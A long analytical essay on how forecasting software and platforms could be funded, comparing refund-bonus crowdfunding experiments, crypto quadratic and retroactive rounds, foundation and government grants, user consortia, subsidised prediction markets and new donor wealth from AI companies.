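In 2019, Cason and Zubrickas made the game more like online crowdfunding by letting pledges accumulate during each campaign and varying the number of projects to choose from. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas combined some of those sessions with new ones, for a total of 280 students at Purdue University.

The students played in groups of ten. Each saw a private value for a project, drawn at random from 20 to 100 experimental dollars, and the group had two minutes to pledge 300. If the group reached that total, each member received their own value, whether or not they had contributed. The groups always had two projects to choose from, with different bonus rules. The students earned an average of $26.25 in real money.

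In the main comparison, some projects had no refund bonus, some paid pledgers 20% of their pledges if the project was not funded, and some paid this bonus only on pledges made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Early bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 170 | 220 | 230 |
| Success rate | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
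| Average bonus cost per campaign | 0 | 21 | 13 |
| Organiser's average return if the work costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Organiser's average return if the work costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

The early bonus raised the success rate by 23.5 percentage points, a relative increase of just over half. The bonus that was available throughout raised it by 17 points. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost less. When the bonus was available throughout, many people waited until the last few seconds to contribute, which left the group little time to make up a shortfall.

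The last two rows of the table show whether the bonuses could pay for themselves. The organiser collects at least 300 from a successful campaign and keeps whatever the work doesn't cost. The early bonus raised the organiser's average return slightly when the work cost 273 and by more when it cost 250, but neither gain is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The bonus available throughout made the organiser worse off in both cases. Whether bonuses pay for themselves therefore depends on their design and on the organiser charging more than the work costs.

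Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a game where groups could fund up to six units of a public good. One of their bonus schemes raised the success rate from 80% to 95% for the first unit and from 53% to 77% for the second. But four of their five schemes lost the organiser money, and the fifth earned less than offering no bonus.

A newer experiment gave participants more reason to free-ride. They played property owners deciding whether to sell to a buyer who needed several of them to agree. Owners who held out could earn more if enough others sold. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that in the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often the group met the threshold.

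### The bonus as a signal of quality

An organiser who expects a campaign to fail has good reason not to promise a refund bonus, so offering one could reassure people that the project is good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested this with 168 Purdue students in *Signaling Quality* (2024), which the journal Management Science later accepted.

Each project needed two investors to contribute $1 each. A good project returned $3 to each investor, a bad one lost their money, and a dollar invested elsewhere returned a safe $1.50. Organisers knew whether their project was good. If it was bad, each investor had a 25% chance of receiving a warning. In some sessions the organisers chose whether to offer a $1 bonus, and in others the computer assigned bonuses at random.

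Organisers who could choose whether to offer a bonus did so for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Investors funded 46% of the good projects in these sessions, compared with 17.5% when the bonuses were random. They funded about 13% of bad projects in both cases. This is good evidence that the choice to offer a bonus conveyed useful information.

The experiment gave organisers $1.50 each round, enough to cover the bonus. In practice, a volunteer who builds an excellent forecasting tool may have no money to risk, while a company with a mediocre tool can easily afford a bonus. Users might then think the company's tool is better because it comes with a bonus. Even in the laboratory, organisers offered no bonus on 30% of good projects, although those who offered one earned an average of $2.39, compared with $1.65 for those who didn't.

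### Known values and real tools

The students in the 2021 experiment knew exactly what a project was worth to them and the range of other people's values, and the experimenters guaranteed delivery. Cason and colleagues deliberately made every project worth funding, so that they could study coordination separately from the problem of choosing good projects. The lowest total value was 469, and the threshold was 300.

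Analysts considering a forecasting tool have to guess how much it will improve their decisions. Some potential users will never hear about the campaign, and those who do may doubt that the developer can finish the work. A refund bonus reduces the worry that other people won't pledge, but it doesn't help an analyst judge whether the tool is worth $9,000. An organiser who overestimates the tool's value could lose money by having to pay bonuses when the campaign fails.

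### Trials outside the laboratory

Yaseen Mowzer, a software developer, knew of only four earlier trials of these contracts when proposing a platform for them. The table adds two later campaigns to the list in Mowzer's *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* (2023).

| Campaign | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to the Center for Election Science | not reported | Succeeded, with $300 from 20 people |
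| Book review | $250 | Failed, with $225 from nine people |
| Dark mode for the Manifold website | 2,500 in play money | Failed, but Manifold added it anyway |
| House dinners in Berkeley | $700 | Failed |
| EnsureDone, Mowzer's platform | $629 | Succeeded, with $2,173 |
| Make Sunsets, a test of reflecting sunlight | $1,000 | Failed, and pledgers earned a bonus |

Two of the six campaigns succeeded, raising less than $2,500 between them. The trials had no comparison groups and differed in many ways, so they give little evidence of whether the bonuses helped. The book review came within one pledge of its target, but Mowzer notes that nobody could see the total during the campaign. Panickssery offered backers of the Berkeley dinners a 25% return if the campaign failed (*dominant assurance contract experiment 2 berkeley house*). Commenters called it a scam and asked whether it was legal, and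 the payment links didn't work for the first few days.

Mowzer used a prediction market to set EnsureDone's funding target. The market put the chance of raising $829 at about 30%, so Mowzer lowered the target to $629, which had a 45% chance. Donations increased sharply after Tabarrok promoted the campaign on the blog Marginal Revolution, and Mowzer eventually received more than three times the target. Because of that publicity, the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer could raise.

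EnsureDone launched in November 2023 with three projects, according to Mowzer's *Update #2 to “Dominant Assurance Contract Platform”*. Marginal Revolution's *World’s First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024) reported that the Make Sunsets campaign failed. No results from a larger campaign on EnsureDone appear to be public. Cason and colleagues mention that Próspera, a privately run city in Honduras, has also used refund bonuses to pay for local public goods, but they give no amounts.

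In a more careful trial in Rhode Island in 2014, Liu and colleagues wrote to 2,000 households asking for money to delay the harvest on a ten-acre hayfield so that birds could nest there. Some letters offered a $20 or $40 bonus if the campaign failed, and others offered only a refund. About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable. A total of 66 people gave $4,377, and the bonuses had no clear effect on how many took part. Some recipients found it strange that a charity would offer to pay them. With so few donors spread over five versions of the letter, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

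Other platforms test conditional pledges but don't necessarily pay a bonus. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 348* sought testers for one called Spartacus.app, but no funding results appear to be public. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok still bases the case for bonuses on laboratory work.

Plain assurance contracts have a much longer record. Cason and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of Kickstarter projects reach their goals, compared with 9% on Indiegogo, where organisers can choose to keep whatever they raise. The two sites attract different projects, so the threshold may not explain the gap. Most Kickstarter projects also aren't public goods, and backers often get a product in return.

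### One-off work and yearly upkeep

Tabarrok limits the theory to goods that come in natural lumps, such as a bridge or a lighthouse, or whose efficient size someone can work out. A new feature or dataset for a forecasting tool often meets this condition, because the developer can estimate its cost, describe what users will get and refuse to start without the money.

Open-source projects have already raised money through assurance contracts without refund bonuses. Mowzer lists successful Kickstarter campaigns for Magit, which helps programmers track changes to their code, and for better text and vector drawing in the painting program Krita. A third project, Akira, reached only 38% of its target. Molthrop's proposal for a set of small forecasting tools might have suited assurance contracts, since each tool could have had its own price and threshold.

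Potential backers have to believe that the developer won't do the work without the money. Manifold added dark mode after its campaign failed, which was good for its users but gave them a reason not to pledge next time. One of Mowzer's readers similarly argued that if Element, a company that develops open-source chat software, would keep developing it anyway, an assurance contract gives nobody a new reason to pay.

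This is a serious problem for maintenance. QURI has already committed funding to keep Guesstimate online, so a threat to switch it off next month would not be credible. Switching it off because a campaign fell $5 short would also hurt everyone who uses it.

Maintenance often has no natural threshold either, because half the money still pays for some repairs. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) studied a game in which every contribution produced some benefit and reaching a threshold produced more. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. This suggests that refunds matter less when partial funding is useful, though the result comes from one laboratory game.

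An annual campaign also has to succeed every year. At the early bonus's 67% success rate, a tool would have a 30% chance of being funded three years in a row and a 14% chance of being funded five years in a row. These figures assume each year's result is independent, which may be too pessimistic because people who have paid once might be more willing to pay again. But support can also fade, and success rates fell over repeated rounds in the 2021 experiment.

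A single contract could cover several years, which would reduce the number of campaigns. For a calculator that costs $60,000 a year to maintain, a five-year contract would need $300,000 in pledges. But many users couldn't commit money so far ahead, and someone would have to hold the funds and check that the work continued. A standing consortium of paying users would also avoid annual campaigns.

### Bonus hunters and organisers who top up

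Some people may pledge only because they expect the campaign to fail. Someone with no use for the ten-organisation tool could pledge $9,000 for a possible $2,000 bonus, and would profit on average if the chance of failure were above 82%. Tabarrok openly encouraged this in Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023), telling sceptics of EnsureDone to "click on the donation link and make some money". The campaign succeeded, so anyone who followed that advice paid for the platform and received no bonus.

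Bonus hunters make failure more expensive for the organiser and can make an unpopular project look popular. One commenter on Mowzer's proposal feared that traders would routinely push hopeless campaigns to about half their targets, hiding which projects people wanted. If too many traders pledged to the same campaign, they could fund it by accident.

Paying bonuses only on early pledges makes bonus hunting riskier, because hunters must pledge before they can see that failure is almost certain. Splitting a fixed sum among all pledgers also limits what the organiser can lose. A developer could restrict the contract to ten named organisations, but one of them might know that another's rules forbid it to pay, and pledge just to collect the bonus.

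If a sponsor pays the bonuses, the developer can also exploit the contract by proposing a tool that nobody wants and recruiting five friends to pledge. When the campaign fails, the sponsor owes the friends $10,000, which they can share with the developer. Requiring the developer to pay part of each bonus would make this less profitable.

An organiser can also top up a campaign to avoid paying bonuses. If nine of the ten organisations pledge, the developer can secretly pay the missing $9,000 instead of owing $18,000 in bonuses. But if the tenth organisation expects the top-up, it can gain $15,000 by refusing to pledge and only $6,000 by pledging, which brings back the free-riding that the contract was meant to prevent.

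A dishonest or overconfident developer could do more damage by topping up the campaign, collecting $81,000 from the other organisations and never finishing the tool. Another commenter on Mowzer's proposal suggested holding the developer's bonus money until delivery. This would discourage developers from promising work they can't complete, but someone would have to decide whether the finished tool was good enough.

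## Who would supply the money year after year

Quadratic and retroactive funding are rules for dividing money that others have already provided, and they bring in little of their own. In GG24's public quadratic rounds, sponsors supplied 89% of the money. The *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* counts 64 different projects, so the average project got about $570 from its donors and $4,700 from the sponsors. Donations had fallen by about 60% from the previous round, according to Gitcoin, though the previous round had three times as many entries.

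A retroactive round also needs a funder to supply the money its judges award. Impact certificates let investors pay first, but the investors expect a foundation to pay them back. Assurance contracts raise money from users, but the trials outside the laboratory collected only a few thousand dollars each. A developer who wants a tool to last therefore has to know who supplies the money and what would make them stop.

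### Gitcoin's sponsors and its ether

The Ethereum Foundation sponsored the matching pool first, and cryptocurrency companies and investors followed. By November 2021 the pool held roughly $15 million, which Gitcoin described as enough for 15 rounds. Gitcoin listed six reasons why sponsors gave, and *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* notes that only one was charity. Another was to "prove that ethereum can fund public goods". Sponsors with that aim may lose interest once they have shown this, or may have less to give after a market crash.

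Much of the pool was in ether, Ethereum's currency. In November 2023 the pool held about 8,917 ether, worth around $16 million. The same coins would have been worth $44 million at the record price of $4,946 given in EconoTimes' *Ether's $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026), and $12 million at $1,400, roughly the price in early December 2026.

The pool's actual value fell from just under $24 million in December 2024 to $10.2 million in July 2026. Gitcoin's two main rounds in that period paid out at most $4.4 million in total, including partners' money, so falling prices were probably the larger cause. Ether has stayed weak since then, closing at its low for the year on 5 December after trading above $3,000 earlier in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026).

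Gitcoin knew about this risk. Mathildadv.eth (2025), in *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification*, called the pool "heavily denominated in ETH" and planned to move more of it into stablecoins, which aim to hold a fixed value in dollars. In February 2026 Gitcoin's voters also approved a small endowment, to which Gitcoin and the funding platform Octant would each contribute $1 million. Future rounds would spend only the yield.

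An endowment could in principle pay for a tool indefinitely, but it would have to be large. In *Gitcoin × Octant Yield-Powered Matching Pilot*, Mathildadv.eth expected a 4.5% yield on $2 million to produce $32,000 a quarter, but it would produce $22,500, or $90,000 a year. At that yield, replacing the $1.175 million that Gitcoin put into GG24 would take an endowment of about $26 million, more than the whole pool held in December 2024.

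Gitcoin has kept its promise to spend the pool on public goods, but it has changed what it counts as a public good. In late 2025 it planned to raise a fund and invest in promising projects from its rounds (Gitcoin, 2025). By July 2026 it was building an app to help people find local shops, events and volunteer work. Its grants are moving from open-source software to "jobs, mutual aid, physical space", according to MathildaDV (2026) in *Gitcoin DAO*. Forecasting software was never Gitcoin's main interest, and it now fits Gitcoin's priorities even less well.

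### Optimism's tokens and fees

The value of Optimism's retroactive rewards depended on the price of its token, OP. OP reached $4.84 in 2024 and traded at just under $0.14 in February 2026, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In August, The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* gave a value for another of Optimism's reserves that works out to about $0.09 per OP.

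Optimism still had 777.6 million uncommitted OP reserved for retroactive funding that month. At 9 cents each, they were worth about $71 million, compared with $3.8 billion at the record price, and selling them all would have pushed the price down further.

Falling token prices also disrupt budgets partway through the year. PGov, Gonna.eth and colleagues asked Optimism to reprice several councils' OP budgets halfway through a season because their programmes had fixed workloads and costs. A forecasting team paid in tokens would have the same problem with fixed costs such as rent.

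Network fees are a more ordinary source of income. Hassan reports in *Optimism Proposes Using Half Its Revenue to Buy Back OP Tokens* that Optimism collected 5,868 ether in the year before January 2026, worth about $16 million at the time. But much of it came from Base, a network owned by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Base had supplied 41% of Optimism's revenue over its history, and 90% in January.

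In February Coinbase announced that Base would stop using Optimism's software, and Optimism's token, OP, lost a quarter of its value (DL News, *Optimism token price plunges 25% as Coinbase cuts off DAO*). If January was typical, the remaining networks would bring in less than $1 million a year at December's ether price. This estimate is pessimistic because Base's share used to be much lower.

Optimism has also committed half of the revenue to buying back OP for a year. The buybacks may support the value of the reserve, but they don't pay developers. Optimism expects to release no OP for retroactive funding between May 2026 and April 2027.

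A single large voter can decide what happens to such a reserve. Test in Prod, a development team that says Optimism provides all its funding, cast the deciding vote to move the tokens reserved for users into a business fund.

Other networks copied the mechanism, but this didn't always bring in new money. Pocket Network gave away $475,000 in a retroactive round of its own, but part of that money came from rewards it had received from Optimism. Owocki welcomes this as a "funding cascade", which has the advantage that it can reach specialists whom Optimism's voters would have missed.

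### What a typical payout buys

The table gives rough yearly costs and the endowment that would cover each at a 4.5% yield. The Metaculus figure is the total of Open Philanthropy's three largest grants to Metaculus, made from 2022 to 2024, divided by about four years. Metaculus's full costs could be higher.

| What needs paying for | Yearly cost | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for PlayMoney | $2,400 | $53,000 |
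| OpenRefine without a developer | $50,000 | $1.1 million |
| One full-time developer | $150,000 | $3.3 million |
| Two full-time developers | $300,000 | $6.7 million |
| A platform like Metaculus | about $3 million | $67 million |

OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, has a $50,000 budget this year, with $30,000 for a managing director and $20,000 for events, small technical jobs and software licences. Its last developer contract ended in February 2026, and the Sloan Foundation had turned down its initial grant proposal. A $25,000 gift from FLOSS/Fund covers half of the budget.

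The next table converts typical payouts into developer time at $150,000 a year. It values Optimism payouts at the August 2026 price of OP. Recipients who sold their tokens when the price was higher got much more than the table shows.

| Source | Typical payout per project | Developer time |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's 2024 quadratic round | $480 (median match) | 1 day |
| 2023 impact-certificate trial | $1,200–1,700 (average valuation) | 3–4 days |
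| EnsureDone's assurance contract | $2,173 (one campaign) | 5 days |
| Optimism's round 3 | 45,000 OP, or $4,100 (median) | 10 days |
| GG24's public quadratic rounds | $4,700 (average match) | 11 days |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to forecasting toolmakers | about $320,000 (median) | 2 years |

Most of these mechanisms could cover server bills. One average GG24 match could have paid for PlayMoney's servers for almost two years. Raising $50,000 a year is much harder, since a project that reached the $10,000 cap in two Gitcoin rounds a year would still be $30,000 short.

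A project could not pay a full-time developer from its share of a funding round like GG24. All the sponsors' money in GG24's two public quadratic rounds would have paid two developers for a year, and 64 projects shared it. Metaculus costs more per year than the $1.8 million available in all six parts of GG24.

Optimism's rewards are the partial exception. Protocol Guild's 663,000 OP from round 3 would have been worth $3.2 million at the token's record price, enough to run Metaculus for a year. At the August 2026 price, it would have been worth $60,000, the yearly cost of the small cyberattack calculator from the earlier example. No one could responsibly hire staff in expectation of a reward whose value varies this much.

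Spreading payments over time would help a little. Protocol Guild releases money to its contributors gradually, and dwddao and colleagues report that it has channelled more than $30 million to over 190 people. A forecasting tool could likewise spread the reward from a good year over three bad ones, though it may never have a good year.

Crowd mechanisms also cost money to run. According to Gitcoin's history of the pool, between $125,500 and $170,680 of the GG24 matching request was for running the rounds. That was 10–15% of Gitcoin's contribution, or about a developer's salary.

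### Grants from foundations and governments

Direct grants are still the only funding source on record to have paid for a forecasting platform at Metaculus's scale. Grantees receive dollars before the work begins, and one application can cover two years. Funders can also stop grants easily, as Coefficient Giving showed when it closed its Forecasting Fund soon after inviting proposals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation process has been the steadier source for small tools. Its main grants to forecasting toolmakers since 2020 total about $3.5 million, or about $500,000 a year, which would pay for three developers across the whole field. But no recipient could count on a steady amount, and most of the money has depended on Jaan Tallinn.

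Governments have steadier incomes. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for open-source software, had €17 million in 2024. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) compares the fund with tea, a project that plans to reward open-source developers in its own cryptocurrency.

Applicants to the German fund answer 12 open-ended questions about why their software matters and how they will use the money. Technical staff assess the answers, outside experts review the plan, and approval can take six months. To join tea, a developer adds a small file to a page on GitHub. Tea then estimates the software's impact with a formula based on PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

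Swierzy and colleagues judged the German fund highly resistant to fraud and tea highly vulnerable. They uncovered a Sybil attack associated with tea on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, even though tea's tokens had no cash value yet. Faking links between packages takes much less work than persuading several experts that a fake project is important. The study covers only one programme of each kind, but the same problem applies to any scheme that would pay forecasting tools automatically for being used or cited.

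The Sovereign Tech Fund would still be a poor match for most forecasting tools. It pays for established software that other programs build on, and excludes prototypes and user-facing applications. This probably rules out Metaculus, Fatebook and Guesstimate. Squiggle is a closer match because it is a programming language, but applicants would have to show that important software depends on it. A government that wanted forecasts for its own decisions could pay for them through a different programme.

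### Users who pay together

Users could form a consortium and pay a yearly fee. Companies do this for GraphQL, a language programs use to request data from one another. Members of the GraphQL Foundation (2026) approve its budget through a governing board. In 2025 the foundation spent $17,729 (2.9%) more than forecast, which implies total spending of about $630,000. That is roughly the cost of four developers, although the money also pays for a conference and community work.

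If the ten organisations from the assurance-contract example each paid $9,000 a year, the total of $90,000 would cover OpenRefine's basic budget and a part-time programmer. An eleventh organisation could still free-ride by using the tool without joining, but a consortium can offer its members something outsiders don't get, such as a vote on which features come next.

Companies can also leave. Swierzy and colleagues cite research on OpenStack, a set of programs for running data centres, which found that many companies withdrew after achieving their goals or failing to. Another study they review found that projects dominated by companies were less likely to survive. A forecasting consortium would be safer with many small members than with one or two large ones, especially if a large member was an AI company with views about the forecasts.

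Individual donations are a weaker source. Swierzy and colleagues report that donations rarely give an open-source maintainer an income above the poverty line. Users are also less willing to support stable, established projects, because they assume that someone is already maintaining them. A reliable tool may therefore have more trouble than others raising money for its upkeep.

Commercial revenue is growing quickly, but mostly from selling private answers. Mohamed Elrashid's prize-winning essay, which Manifund quotes, describes two companies that use AI to simulate how people and organisations will behave. Aaru raised $50 million in December 2025, and Simile raised $100 million two months later. Their combined $150 million is about ten times the main grants to forecasting toolmakers since 2020. Mantic, which sells forecasts more directly, raised only $4 million.

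These investments show that companies will pay for help in anticipating the future, but not that anyone will pay for a public website. Investors want a return, and a company that gave its best forecasts away would have less to sell. Metaculus sells private services alongside its public questions. The income could support the public site in a good year, but the staff would always have a reason to serve the paying customers first.

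### Subsidised prediction markets

A sponsor can also pay for forecasts by subsidising betting. The sponsor offers to take either side of a bet, so people who know something useful can profit by trading. The sponsor may lose most of the subsidy to those traders if they are much better informed than the market, but may otherwise recover much of it.

Sempere sketched a plan for 100 Polymarket questions about AI, each with $1 million of liquidity, which would tie up $100 million. That amount would fund Metaculus for about 33 years at $3 million a year, and the liquidity for a single question would maintain the cyberattack calculator for more than 16 years. Any money the sponsor lost would go to successful traders, not to maintaining Squiggle or Fatebook.

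In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere thinks the plan would be worth doing if funding were abundant, because pundits who dismiss or exaggerate AI progress would have to face prices backed by money. But Sempere doesn't consider it the most efficient use of $100 million, and would rather support a few forecasting organisations that could do a good job for less.

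Another of Sempere's suggestions gives a clearer reason for someone to pay every year. A philanthropist could promise to release $100 million for emergency work once a trusted forecast put the chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled cyberattack above some level, such as 5%. Because the forecast would determine whether the money was released, the philanthropist would have a reason to spend $150,000 a year, or 0.15% of the promised sum, on keeping it accurate and secure.

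### New money from AI companies

The largest possible new source is the wealth of people who own shares in AI companies. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. An essay by Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta cites an estimate that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match those gifts.

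Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. That is more than four times the valuation behind the earlier estimate. Scaled up to match, the co-founders' pledges would be worth about $175 billion, although new shares will have reduced the co-founders' percentage stakes and the share price has been volatile.

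A tiny fraction of this $175 billion would greatly increase the budgets of forecasting tools. The main grants to toolmakers since 2020 total $14.8 million, less than 0.01% of it. A $67 million endowment for a platform like Metaculus would take about 0.04%.

But donors who pledge to give away a share of their wealth can still choose who receives it. Coefficient Giving's donors also had enough money to keep the Forecasting Fund open. The new donors will hear from people working on AI safety, biological risks, global health and animal welfare, and they may find Abramovitch's case against forecasting convincing. Austin Chen of Manifund, who disagrees with Abramovitch, would like to "resurrect" the Forecasting Fund.

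There are more donors than in the past. Chen contrasts about 100 Anthropic donors with the single fortune behind Coefficient Giving. If several of them supported a tool independently, it could survive one donor's change of mind. Quadratic or retroactive funding might also be useful to them, because these rules are meant to help large groups of donors who have little time to compare projects.

The donors' wealth would also depend on AI, the subject of many of the forecasts. A public estimate that AI was becoming too dangerous to release could lower Anthropic's share price, and one that AI revenue would keep doubling could raise it. An endowment would reduce this conflict of interest because the donors could not threaten to withhold next year's money. With a yearly grant, they would have that power even if they never used it.

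### What cheaper AI leaves to pay for

AI is making new software cheaper to build, and can now do much of the programming in a project like Metaculus's rewrite of its site. One engineer may be able to do work that once needed a team. $50,000 could therefore buy more development than it would have a few years ago, and the larger crowd payouts could be enough to fund some of it.

Maintenance gets cheaper too, but someone still has to approve each change and take responsibility if it exposes users' private forecasts. Swierzy and colleagues note that making it easier to take part in a project can attract many low-quality contributions. AI makes contributions much easier to write than to check, so QURI's part-time contractors could receive far more code than they have time to read.

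As software becomes easier to write, the case for sharing it may also weaken. An analyst who can have an AI write a risk calculator in an afternoon has less reason to pay for Guesstimate. But the analyst can't build a public record of who predicted what this way, or a community whose members check one another's questions. Private software is therefore less of a threat to Metaculus and Fatebook, which are valuable mainly for their users' forecasts and the records of how those turned out.

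Using AI to make forecasts replaces some wages with computing bills. If a platform has AI forecasters update 500 questions every week at $5 per update, it pays $130,000 a year, almost as much as it would pay to employ a developer. The price of each update will probably fall, but the platform may then ask more questions or let the AI do more research on each.

AI companies could cover these bills by donating computing credits, which would cost them less than donating the same value in cash. They would then help pay for public forecasts about their own products.
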